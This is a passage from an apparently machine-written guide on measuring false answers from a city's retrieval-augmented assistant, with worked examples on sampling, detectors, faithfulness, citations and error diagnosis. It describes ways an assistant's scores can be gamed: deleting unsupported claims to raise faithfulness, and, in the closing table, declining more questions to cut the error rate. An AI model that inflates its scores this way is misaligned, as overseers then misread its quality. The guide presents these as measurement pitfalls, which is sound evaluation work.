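For a random sample, software picks 400 of the week's 20,000 answers, giving each the same chance of being picked. The first 400 answers from Monday would be unsuitable, because people may ask different questions at the weekend. A sample of 400 answers that an automatic monitor had flagged as suspicious would also be unsuitable, because it would include only answers that looked wrong.

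### The margin of error

Suppose staff check the 400 answers and find that 24 are false, a rate of 6%. Another random 400 from the same week would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this: if staff drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small percentages:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

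Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the sample size (400) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 4.1% to 8.8%, or roughly 800 to 1,750 false answers a week. The simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.7% to 8.3%, but it fails when a sample contains no errors because it then runs from 0% to 0%.

When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, also gave the 0.6% limit for the city's 500 test questions. It comes from setting the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p, the true error rate. With no errors in 400 answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 150 false answers a week. The Wilson formula gives a higher limit of 0.95%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance that the limit is too low, instead of 5%.

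Both calculations assume that staff or the grader marked every answer correctly. A larger sample does nothing to correct marking mistakes.

### Comparing two periods

The city may want to know whether the error rate has risen from 6% to 9% since the spring. The number of answers it needs from each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two rates are p₁ = 0.06 and p₂ = 0.09. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a rise of this size if it has happened, at 80%. The required sample is about 1,200 answers from each period, or three weeks of samples at 400 a week. With only 400 from each period, the power falls to about 36%, so staff would miss the rise nearly two-thirds of the time.

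The number of answers needed to detect a change depends heavily on the size of the change. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% takes about 350 answers per period, while detecting a rise from 6% to 7% takes about 9,500. The software library in *evalci* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation and can also calculate the power of a given sample size. Small demographic groups and repeated weekly alarms need separate calculations.

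This formula is for two separate samples of different questions. A probe set uses the same questions in both periods, so their difficulty stays the same and the comparison can be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired questions, but that formula doesn't apply to two live samples.

### Oversampling risky topics

Someone who is given the wrong deadline for rent assistance can lose their home. If 2,000 of the week's 20,000 answers are about rent assistance, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 40 of them. Staff might therefore check 200 answers about rent assistance and 200 about everything else.

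Suppose they find 30 false answers in the first group (15%) and 10 in the second (5%). The raw total is 40 out of 400, or 10%, which is far too high as an overall rate because rent assistance makes up half the sample but a tenth of the traffic. The correct calculation weights each topic by its share of traffic:

overall rate = Σ (Nₕ/N) × pₕ = 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%

Nₕ is the number of answers on topic h that week, N is the week's total and pₕ is the error rate in that topic's sample. Staff must therefore sort all of the week's answers by topic, not just the ones they check. They should also record each answer's chance of selection, here 1 in 10 for rent assistance and 1 in 90 for the rest, so that a colleague can redo the weighting.

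The standard error of the overall rate is √[Σ (Nₕ/N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ], where nₕ is the number of answers checked on each topic. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a plain random sample of 400, but the margin for rent assistance shrinks from about 11 points to 5.

### Several answers from one conversation

Reviewers often prefer to read whole conversations. For its web pilot, the Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-answer pairs from 419 conversations, about 2.6 per conversation. Errors tend to cluster within conversations. If a resident asks three questions about parking permits and the assistant draws on the same outdated page each time, that page can make all three answers false.

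The design effect measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average answers per conversation − 1)

The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the same conversation are unrelated, and 1 if the answers in each conversation are either all right or all wrong. With 2.6 answers per conversation and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.48. A sample of 400 answers therefore gives about as much precision as 270 independent ones, and the interval around 6% widens from 4.1–8.8% to 3.7–9.5%. The loss of precision is greater when conversations vary a lot in length.

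The city can largely avoid the problem by drawing its 400 answers at random from all 20,000, since they will come from almost 400 different conversations. Reviewers can read the earlier messages for context but mark only the selected answer. Picking one answer from each of 400 random conversations also works, but answers from long conversations are then less likely to be selected and need more weight.

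Probe sets have the same problem. Asking the same 200 questions every night for a week produces 1,400 answers to only 200 distinct questions. *GYROval* recommends averaging the results for each question first and calculating the error from those averages. It also warns against relying on a handful of groups. The usual minimum for the standard correction is about 50 groups. With 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

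### Why complaints give no error rate

Few users rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, so the share of turns on which they reported a fault was even smaller. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two Cisco researchers, put the usual feedback rate for live systems at 0.5% to 5%.

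People who respond to surveys also differ from those who don't. In the GOV.UK Chat web pilot, users asked an average of 2.4 questions each, but the average was about 3.7 among those who gave the 576 survey responses that the Government Digital Service analysed.

A larger number of ratings would not solve the problem. The expected number of thumbs-down ratings is

D = N × [e × a + (1 − e) × b]

where e is the error rate, a is the chance that a resident marks down a false answer and b is the chance that they mark down a correct one. The city knows D and N but none of the other three. Suppose it receives 142 thumbs-down ratings in a week and b is 0.5%. The error rate could be 6%, with residents marking down 4% of false answers, or 12%, with residents marking down 2.25%.

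Morandi and Viswanathan found in a simulation that weighting the ratings by topic doesn't help much. GPT-4 scored about 62% of the answers in their data as good, and simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. The raw share of positive ratings was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 36%, because dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic. Adding assumptions about how much more often dissatisfied users respond raised the estimate to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest basing those assumptions on the feedback counts, but the counts also depend on the error rate. To learn how often residents report false answers, the city would have to check a random sample, which would give it the error rate directly.

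Users even rate some errors positively. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Follow-up messages such as "that's not what I asked" provide more data. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, over 13 times the share with explicit ratings. But these messages, too, show only the errors that users notice. Long conversations also dominate this evidence. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages late in long conversations.

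Complaints are much more useful for fixing particular faults. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with simulated user feedback and 43% without it. A larger model fixed 96% and 86%. In real conversations, however, an automated check classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. City staff should therefore verify each complaint before treating it as an error. They can then add the confirmed ones to the probe set.

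## Checking answers against the retrieved passages

The city's log holds the passages that the model received for each of the week's 400 sampled answers. Staff can compare each answer with its passages without knowing the correct fee or deadline. This measures only whether the answer is faithful to the passages, so an answer passes if it repeats the outdated $60 fee from them.

### Five claims and one score

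Suppose a resident asks how to get a second parking permit. According to the retrieved passages, the annual fee is $60, applicants need proof of address, permits last 12 months, residents can renew online, and disabled residents are exempt from the fee. The assistant replies that a second permit costs $60 a year, requires proof of address, lasts two years, and can be renewed online or at any branch library without an appointment. Staff check this reply in four steps.

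1. They split it into claims that make sense on their own, so "it lasts two years" becomes "a second residents' parking permit lasts two years".
2. They compare each claim with all the passages that the model received.
3. They mark the claim as supported, contradicted or absent.
4. They divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

| Claim | What the passages contain | Mark |
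|---|---|---|
| A second permit costs $60 a year | The same fee | Supported |
| Applicants need proof of address | The same requirement | Supported |
| The permit lasts two years | A length of 12 months | Contradicted |
| Residents can renew online | The same procedure | Supported |
| Any branch library renews permits without an appointment | Nothing about libraries | Absent |

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

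The same reply can get different scores depending on how staff split it into claims. Staff could split the library claim into "libraries renew permits" and "nobody needs an appointment there". The passages support neither, so the score falls to 3 out of 6, or 50%. If staff keep the library claim whole but split the first claim into "a second permit costs $60" and "the fee is annual", the score rises to 4 out of 6, or 67%. The city therefore has to keep its splitting method fixed, and it can't compare its score with one from an organisation that splits replies differently.

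The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim does not depend on how staff divide answers into claims, but it penalises longer answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of five-claim answers and 18% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim.

Language models usually split the answers into claims, and they do it fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 did not make sense on their own, and the model had missed three other claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support, so that the splitting model's mistakes don't count against the assistant.

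In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the splitter only the answer, so that the passages cannot influence how it words the claims. They also have it keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt. If the splitter turns "you may qualify for a discount" into "you qualify for a discount", it creates an error that the assistant did not make.

Greetings and offers of further help contain no claims, so staff leave them out. A reply that declines to answer gets no score, and staff should count such replies separately.

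### What each kind of detector needs

Checking 400 answers by hand every week is slow. Programs called detectors automatically compare answers with the retrieved passages, checking either each claim separately or the whole answer at once.

| Kind of detector | How it works | What the city would need |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A small model estimates whether one text follows from another | The passages and the answer |
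| Prompted grader | A general language model follows written marking instructions | The same, plus a payment for each call |
| Trained classifier | A model learns from labelled answers to mark unsupported text | The same, plus labelled answers or a ready-made classifier |
| Repeated sampling | The assistant answers the same question several times, and software looks for statements that vary | The ability to rerun the model on the same passages |
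| Activations of the answering model | A classifier reads the intermediate numbers that the model computes | Access to the model's internals, and usually labelled answers |
| Activations of a proxy | A second, open model reads the passages and the answer, and a classifier reads its activations | An open model on the city's own machines, and labelled answers |

Repeated sampling relies on invented details changing from one run to the next, so it will miss the library claim if the model makes that claim every time. It also multiplies the computation needed. Yu and colleagues generated ten extra answers for each one they checked with SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind.

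Methods that read the answering model's activations can show where a statement came from. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how much each fragment of an answer drew on the passages and how much on the model's own earlier text. Unsupported fragments tend to depend more on the earlier text. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) trains a small detector inside the answering model to score each token as the model writes it. The city can use neither method, because it rents its model and the provider does not reveal the activations.

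Using a second model as a proxy avoids this restriction. The proxy did not write the answer, but its activations still differ between text that matches the passages and text that doesn't. A proxy does not work for every internal signal, however. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit with several kinds of detector, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) did not report uncertainty scores from a proxy because such scores poorly match the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. Even when they could read that model directly, its uncertainty was a weak sign of unsupported text.

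Many of the city's most harmful errors would be wrong fees, dates and office names. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks details like these directly. It picks out the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer, finds the best-matching piece of evidence for each, and compares wording, meaning and figures. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, because these often make accidental matches disappear. They use the results to train a single model to do the checking.

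### RAGTruth and its missing labels

Researchers need answers with known faults to test how well a detector works. Many use *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers by six models from 2023. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked every stretch of text that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. They added an extra tag to unsupported statements that might be true, so that users of the data can exclude them.

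Of the answers to questions, 29% contained at least one fault, ranging from 48 of 989 for GPT-4 to 510 of 989 for the smallest Llama 2 model. These rates are too old to describe current assistants, so the collection is now useful mainly for testing fault detectors.

Two annotators read each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it had a fault and 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault. But two people can agree because both missed the same error. A later check of 408 answers found many such errors, raising the number of stretches of text marked as faulty from 86 to 865.

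Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test portion. A language model's verdict differed from the original label on 1,546 of them, and two of the researchers reviewed each of those. After the review, 1.68 times as many answers were labelled faulty as before. For one answer newly labelled faulty, the source reported 100 people ill, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew, but the answer said 100 passengers and 5 crew.

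Under the original labels, a detector therefore loses marks for finding real errors that the annotators missed. The new labels are more complete, but they may favour detectors built on language models, because a language model selected the answers for review. A random check of 70 answers that the reviewers had skipped found over 98% of the labels correct, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The team that produced the new labels also designed one of the detectors it tested on them.

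Long passages make human marking even harder. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+, a new collection with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The city should have at least two people read each answer it uses to test a detector, and a third settle any disagreements.

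### How well recent detectors work

This research uses four measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty answer a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

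RT4CHART, a prompted grader from Yu and colleagues, checks each claim first against overlapping windows of 25 sentences, then against all the passages together in case the evidence is spread out. They compared it with other kinds of detector on the 2,675 relabelled answers.

| Detector | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | Prompted grader | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Vectara | Entailment model | 89.4% | 60.8% | 72.4% |
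| LettuceDetect | Trained classifier | 90.7% | 54.5% | 68.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated sampling | 100% | 16.7% | 28.6% |

The three older detectors are usually right when they flag an answer, but they miss many faults. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which may explain some of its misses. SelfCheckGPT's results depend heavily on its set-up. When Chen and colleagues ran a different version on RAGTruth's questions with the original labels, its recall was above 90%, but only about one in five of the answers it flagged was faulty.

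RT4CHART cost about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, so the city would pay about $4 to check its weekly sample and about $210 to check all 20,000 answers. Switching the grader to GLM-4.7, a newer model, raised recall to 99.2% but lowered precision to 66.3%. GPT-4o mini flagged about 1.2 times as many answers as were really faulty, and GLM-4.7 about 1.5 times as many. A city that made the same switch would see its measured error rate jump even though the assistant had not changed, so it needs to correct for the grader's mistakes before it reports a rate.

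Labelled examples can make a small model competitive with a much more capable one. Parchiev and colleagues tested detectors on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, using the original labels. With instructions alone, GPT-5.4-mini reached an AUROC of 88.8% and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 76.1%. Training on labelled RAGTruth answers raised Qwen3-4B's score to 93.5%. Classifiers that used Qwen3-4B's activations as a proxy reached 88.0% at best.

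Putting a few examples in the grader's instructions takes fewer resources than training it, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that showing a grader answers that people had already marked improved it substantially. When Chen and colleagues added three examples that their grader had got wrong, its F1 on TRIVIA+ barely changed, from 69.4% to 69.2%.

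Proxies are attractive because they can be very small. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 81% and 84%, and the highest F1 was 71.7%. Each check took one pass through the proxy. However, the classifiers were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than MiniCheck, an established entailment model, on a collection they had not trained on. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to having cut the source texts in their training data to 1,200 characters.

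In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy model to check GPT-4.1 mini's answers about company finances. The proxy's F1 was 75.4%, close to the 76.9% that GPT-5 achieved when prompted to grade the answers, but only 63% of the answers the proxy flagged were faulty, compared with 92% for GPT-5. This result is weaker because other models supplied the labels, and such labels can be misleading. One of Chen and colleagues' prompted graders had an F1 of 92.9% against labels from a language model but 69.2% against labels from people.

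They also found two conditions under which a published score is likely to overstate a detector's performance on a live assistant. Their trained classifier had an F1 of 99.6% on errors a model had written on request, but no more than about 67% on errors that arose naturally. Every detector also did worse on long source texts. The trained classifier's F1 was 72.5% on texts under 1,000 characters and 50.4% on texts over 5,000, while the prompted grader's fell from 71.2% to 62.1%. If the city's assistant receives ten passages per question, their combined length could easily exceed 5,000 characters.

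Scores from different papers can rarely be ranked together. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a further study of proxies on RAGTruth, reports that some earlier results cover one model's answers while others combine answers from all six models, and that some published speeds come from different hardware. The city will learn more by running two or three detectors on a few hundred of its own answers that staff have already marked.

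### Checking the citations

An answer can be entirely faithful to the retrieved passages and still cite the wrong page. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) distinguishes whether every sentence that makes a claim has a citation from whether the cited source supports the sentence.

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes how a long-running public evaluation of search systems scores citation precision and recall. A citation gets 1 if the passage supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. Precision is the average of these scores over the citations, and recall measures how far citations support the answer's sentences.

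Suppose the city's assistant writes four sentences. The first gives the $60 fee and cites the fee page, so it scores 1. The second says residents need proof of address and a vehicle registration, but the cited page mentions only proof of address, so it scores 0.5. The third says to go to the library but cites a page that doesn't mention libraries, so it scores 0. The fourth correctly says that disabled residents pay nothing but has no citation. Citation precision is 1.5 out of 3 citations, or 50%, and citation recall is 1.5 out of 4 sentences, or 37.5%. The fourth sentence counts as supported in the faithfulness score but lowers citation recall because it gives the resident no page to check.

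TREC's rule treats every sentence without a citation as unsupported. That is too strict for a sentence such as "I can also help you find the form", so staff should first decide which sentences need a citation.

Sentences with several citations need their own rule. For example, a sentence that gives both the fee and the proof-of-address requirement may cite a separate page for each. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) compares two earlier methods. ALCE would pass this sentence because the cited pages together support it, but ARGUE would fail it because each page must support the whole sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* instead splits the sentence into smaller claims and checks those. This suits the city best because it shows which part of a sentence lacks support.

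When an assistant lists its sources only at the end of an answer, staff can check whether the listed pages together support each claim, but not whether a reader could tell which page to open for a given claim. Wherever the sources appear, staff should use the page versions in the log.

### Raising the score by deleting text

If the city's software removed the two unsupported claims from the permit reply, faithfulness would rise from 60% to 100%. The resident would no longer read that the permit lasts two years, but would still not learn that it lasts 12 months.

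Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this effect on 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model marked 3,014 as unsupported. They tried three repairs: deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. Replacements and rewrites had to pass a second check, and the software deleted any claim it could not repair. Graders from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families judged whether each answer still contained unsupported text.

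| Repair | Claims kept | Fall in faulty answers, Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 39.2 points | 26.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 points | 22.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 28.4 points | 20.9 points | 1.5 points |

Deletion improved the score most under all three graders, but it removed the most information. One claim stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while the rewrite kept the prison term.

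The ranking of the repairs is much more reliable than the size of the improvements. The graders' estimates of the benefit of deletion differ by a factor of nine, and Gemma accepted only 2.3% of the answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found no fault. The repairs also changed 83.5% of those apparently clean answers. Some of the changes may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the model that chose which claims to repair was often wrong by the annotators' labels. Only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped text that they had marked.

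Keeping more text does not necessarily make an answer better. In one case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, and the study's measure counted this as kept content. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test which version readers found most useful, so their results don't show which repair the city should choose. They do show that a developer can improve a faithfulness score just by making the assistant say less.

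### Measuring what the answer leaves out

The city therefore needs to report completeness as well as faithfulness. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an answer with a single safe fact gets a perfect faithfulness score, and adds a measure of coverage, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. Its examples come from motor racing, where complete race data makes it possible to list every relevant fact. City staff would have to write such lists themselves. For the permit question, the list might include the fee, proof of address, how long the permit lasts, how to renew it and the exemption for disabled residents.

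An omission is usually less harmful than a false statement. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) builds this into its score for each group of required points:

s = (M + λP + μC) ÷ (M + P + S + |μ|C)

M is the number of points the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. λ is the credit for a partly met point, between 0 and 1, and μ is a negative number that sets the penalty for a contradiction. The table applies the formula to four versions of the permit reply with μ = −1. No version partly meets a point, so λ has no effect.

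| Version of the reply | Faithfulness | Completeness | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 60% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Both unsupported claims deleted | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Everything deleted except the fee | 100% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Length corrected to 12 months, library claim deleted | 100% | 80% | 0.8 |

Faithfulness alone cannot distinguish the last three versions, but completeness can. Deleting the false length also gives a better s than leaving it in. The added library claim does not affect s, because libraries are not on the list of required points, so only the faithfulness score detects it.

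Some required points matter more than others. A resident who doesn't know about the exemption may pay $60 unnecessarily, while one who doesn't know about online renewal can find out next year. *Beyond Precision* (2026) gives important facts more weight when measuring completeness, and combines completeness with the share of correct claims in an F1 score. The F1 score is convenient for ranking versions of an assistant, but staff should publish both component scores too, because an assistant that invents details can get the same F1 as one that leaves them out.

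Writing lists of required points for 400 new questions every week would take too long, but staff can write them once for the probe set and update them when the pages change. For the live sample, a grader could list the facts in the passages that the resident needed and check whether the answer gives them, although this would miss any fact that the search failed to retrieve. Staff can also track the average number of claims per answer as a quick warning sign. If a new prompt raises faithfulness from 90% to 96% but the average answer drops from five claims to three, staff should check completeness before they keep the prompt.

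## Checking whether answers are true and finding the stage at fault

A claim can be true, supported by the retrieved passages, both, or neither. The replies about a second parking permit include an example of each.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the passages** | The permit lasts 12 months | The permit costs $60 a year (the page is out of date) |
| **Not supported by the passages** | Branch libraries renew permits | The permit lasts two years |

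A faithfulness check shows which row of this table an answer belongs in, but the city also needs to know which column. Suppose staff trace the causes of the 24 false answers in their weekly sample of 400. Nine contain false claims that the passages do not support. Eleven repeat an out-of-date page, such as the one with the $60 fee. Four use a page about the wrong group of residents. For instance, a 40-year-old resident asks for the rent assistance deadline and gets the one for people over 65, because the passage had lost the heading that named the group.

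The last 15 answers match their passages, so even a perfect faithfulness check would find only 9 of the 24 false answers. It would also flag true additions such as the library claim. If 15 other answers contained only additions of that kind, the check would flag 24 answers, the same as the number of false ones, but 15 of those flagged would be true.

### Finding out what is true

The most direct way to check whether an assistant's answers are true is to compare them with reference answers written by someone who knows the subject. At 15 minutes a question, an expert would need 100 hours to write 400 reference answers. Writing only 100 would take 25 hours, but if the assistant gave false answers to 6 of those questions, its actual error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 12.5%.

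Reference answers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of that test's short factual questions are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or websites disagree on the answer. Comparing an answer with a reference takes judgement too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), two doctoral students labelled 200 model answers as current, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 76%, and a third person settled the other 48. An automatic grader given the reference answers matched the final labels 92.5% of the time. The city's experts can therefore spend their time writing the references and leave most of the comparing to a grader.

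A grader that runs its own searches needs no reference answers, but it can fail in the same ways as the assistant. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a grader built on a small, 9-billion-parameter model. When the grader searched small collections made from the evidence annotators had used, it found everything it needed for 226 of 228 claims. When it searched the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search procedures did not make up the loss.

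The grader also made mistakes when it had the evidence. On the small collections, it returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model gave no firm verdict, and in the other 18 an automatic consistency rule overturned its verdict. For example, the model's reasoning correctly rejected the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, but its verdict field read "supported", and a rule then changed this to "not enough information". A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but staff should still save the grader's evidence and reasoning, because these mistakes can't be identified from the verdict alone.

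The grader also needs sources other than the assistant's own. If it searches the city's website, it will find the outdated parking page and confirm the $60 fee.

Official records avoid this problem for fees and deadlines. Staff could keep a table of 200 of them, taken from council decisions and the permit office's payment system, with the start and end dates for each. Software could then check many answers at almost no cost. But the table won't show whether a resident with an unusual tenancy qualifies for assistance, and someone has to keep it current. Official web pages can also be hard to save. Ahmed and colleagues used software to archive 87 official medical pages, but it saved only 39 because the other sites blocked it or were unavailable.

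The city will probably need all three methods. It can check answers about fees and deadlines against records, have experts review answers on topics where an error could lead to someone losing their home, and use a grader that can run searches for the rest.

### Four questions for each false answer

Once staff know that an answer is false, they can use the log to work through four questions in order to work out whom to ask for a correction.

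1. Was the right document in the index? If the page was missing or out of date, the fault lies with its editors or with the indexing.
2. Did the document reach the prompt? If not, the fault lies in the rewritten query, the search, the reranking or the packing.
3. Did the passages in the prompt contain enough to answer from? If not, staff should look at how the software cut the page, or whether the page omits the detail.
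4. Did the model use them? If it ignored or contradicted adequate passages, the fault lies in generation.

The 11 answers from outdated pages fail at the first question, so a better model or retriever would not fix them. The four answers about the wrong group fail at the second, because the right page was in the index but another page ranked above it. Keeping headings attached to passages may fix these four.

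Suppose that in five of the nine unsupported answers, the model contradicted adequate passages. Those answers fail at the fourth question. In the other four, the search missed the right page and the model made up an answer when it should have declined, so each has two faults. *RAGExplorer* (2026) uses ordered checks like these to assign each wrong answer a single primary cause. This makes the counts for each cause sum to the number of wrong answers, but it hides the second fault. Staff should record both. If the assistant ran several searches, they also need to find the first one that went wrong, as *Doctor-RAG* (2026) does, because later searches may have built on its results.

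Automating the diagnosis is difficult. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) compared their software's diagnoses of 377 wrong answers with their own. The two agreed on the stage at fault 57.8% of the time, whereas choosing retrieval every time would have matched the human diagnosis 43% of the time. The software attributed 122 errors to generation, while the researchers attributed 93 to it.

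Even so, its totals helped them choose repairs. After they split documents at sentence boundaries and gave the model more passages, errors on 3,108 questions fell from 832 to 534. The city has only 24 false answers a week, so it can diagnose each one by hand.

### Measuring the search

Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first k results. Suppose a full answer about the second permit needs two passages, one stating the fee and one stating the exemption for disabled residents, and the retriever ranks them second and seventh.

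recall at 5 = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

recall at 10 = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%

If the prompt has room for five passages, the model never receives the exemption, so staff should set k to the number of passages the prompt holds. They can also compare recall before and after reranking to find which step lost a passage.

Other measures reward a retriever for putting relevant passages near the top. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, here 1/2, and testers average it over many questions. It ignores the exemption completely. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, counts every relevant passage but gives less credit to those further down:

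nDCG = [1/log₂(2 + 1) + 1/log₂(7 + 1)] ÷ [1/log₂(1 + 1) + 1/log₂(2 + 1)] = 0.96 ÷ 1.63 = 0.59

The bottom half is the score for a perfect ranking, with the two passages in first and second place.

All three measures require someone to label the relevant passages. Staff can label them once for the probe set. In the live sample, they need only find the right page for each false answer. Better recall does not guarantee better answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that answer quality did not rise steadily with retrieval quality, possibly because extra passages make it harder for the model to pick out the right one.

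### When the passages are not enough

The third question in the procedure needs a definition of "enough". In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in them. The answer need not be true, so the outdated parking page is sufficient for a question about the fee. A grader can therefore judge sufficiency without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, did so correctly for 93% of 115 difficult examples.

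Joren and colleagues then tested how models answered with and without sufficient passages. Even when the passages were insufficient, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time. Some answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and sometimes a passage supplied the one detail the model lacked. Insufficient passages are therefore a reason to check an answer, but they do not show that it is false.

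Those models also declined to answer less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Part of that drop is desirable, because some passages contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

A clear instruction can prevent many unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked two models three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction to keep to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the small Llama 3.1 model did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say which parts it did not cover reduced the rates to 0% and 6%.

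Most of the remaining errors overstated the material, such as by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". Estimates of how often this happened depended heavily on the grader. One found added claims in 2% of the covered parts of Haiku's answers, and a more capable one found them in 17%. These results come from one author's pilot with 30 cases, so the exact rates may not carry over to other assistants. But the instruction had such a large effect that the city should check its own prompt first.

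### Counting declined answers

An assistant can lower its error rate just by declining more questions. Suppose the week's 400 sampled replies consist of 340 correct answers, 24 false answers and 36 refusals to answer. The table compares these counts with the results of two possible changes.

| Version | Correct | False | Declined | False, of all replies | False, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
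| Current | 340 | 24 | 36 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Withholds half its answers at random | 170 | 12 | 218 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Withholds its least certain answers | 268 | 12 | 120 | 3.0% | 4.3% |

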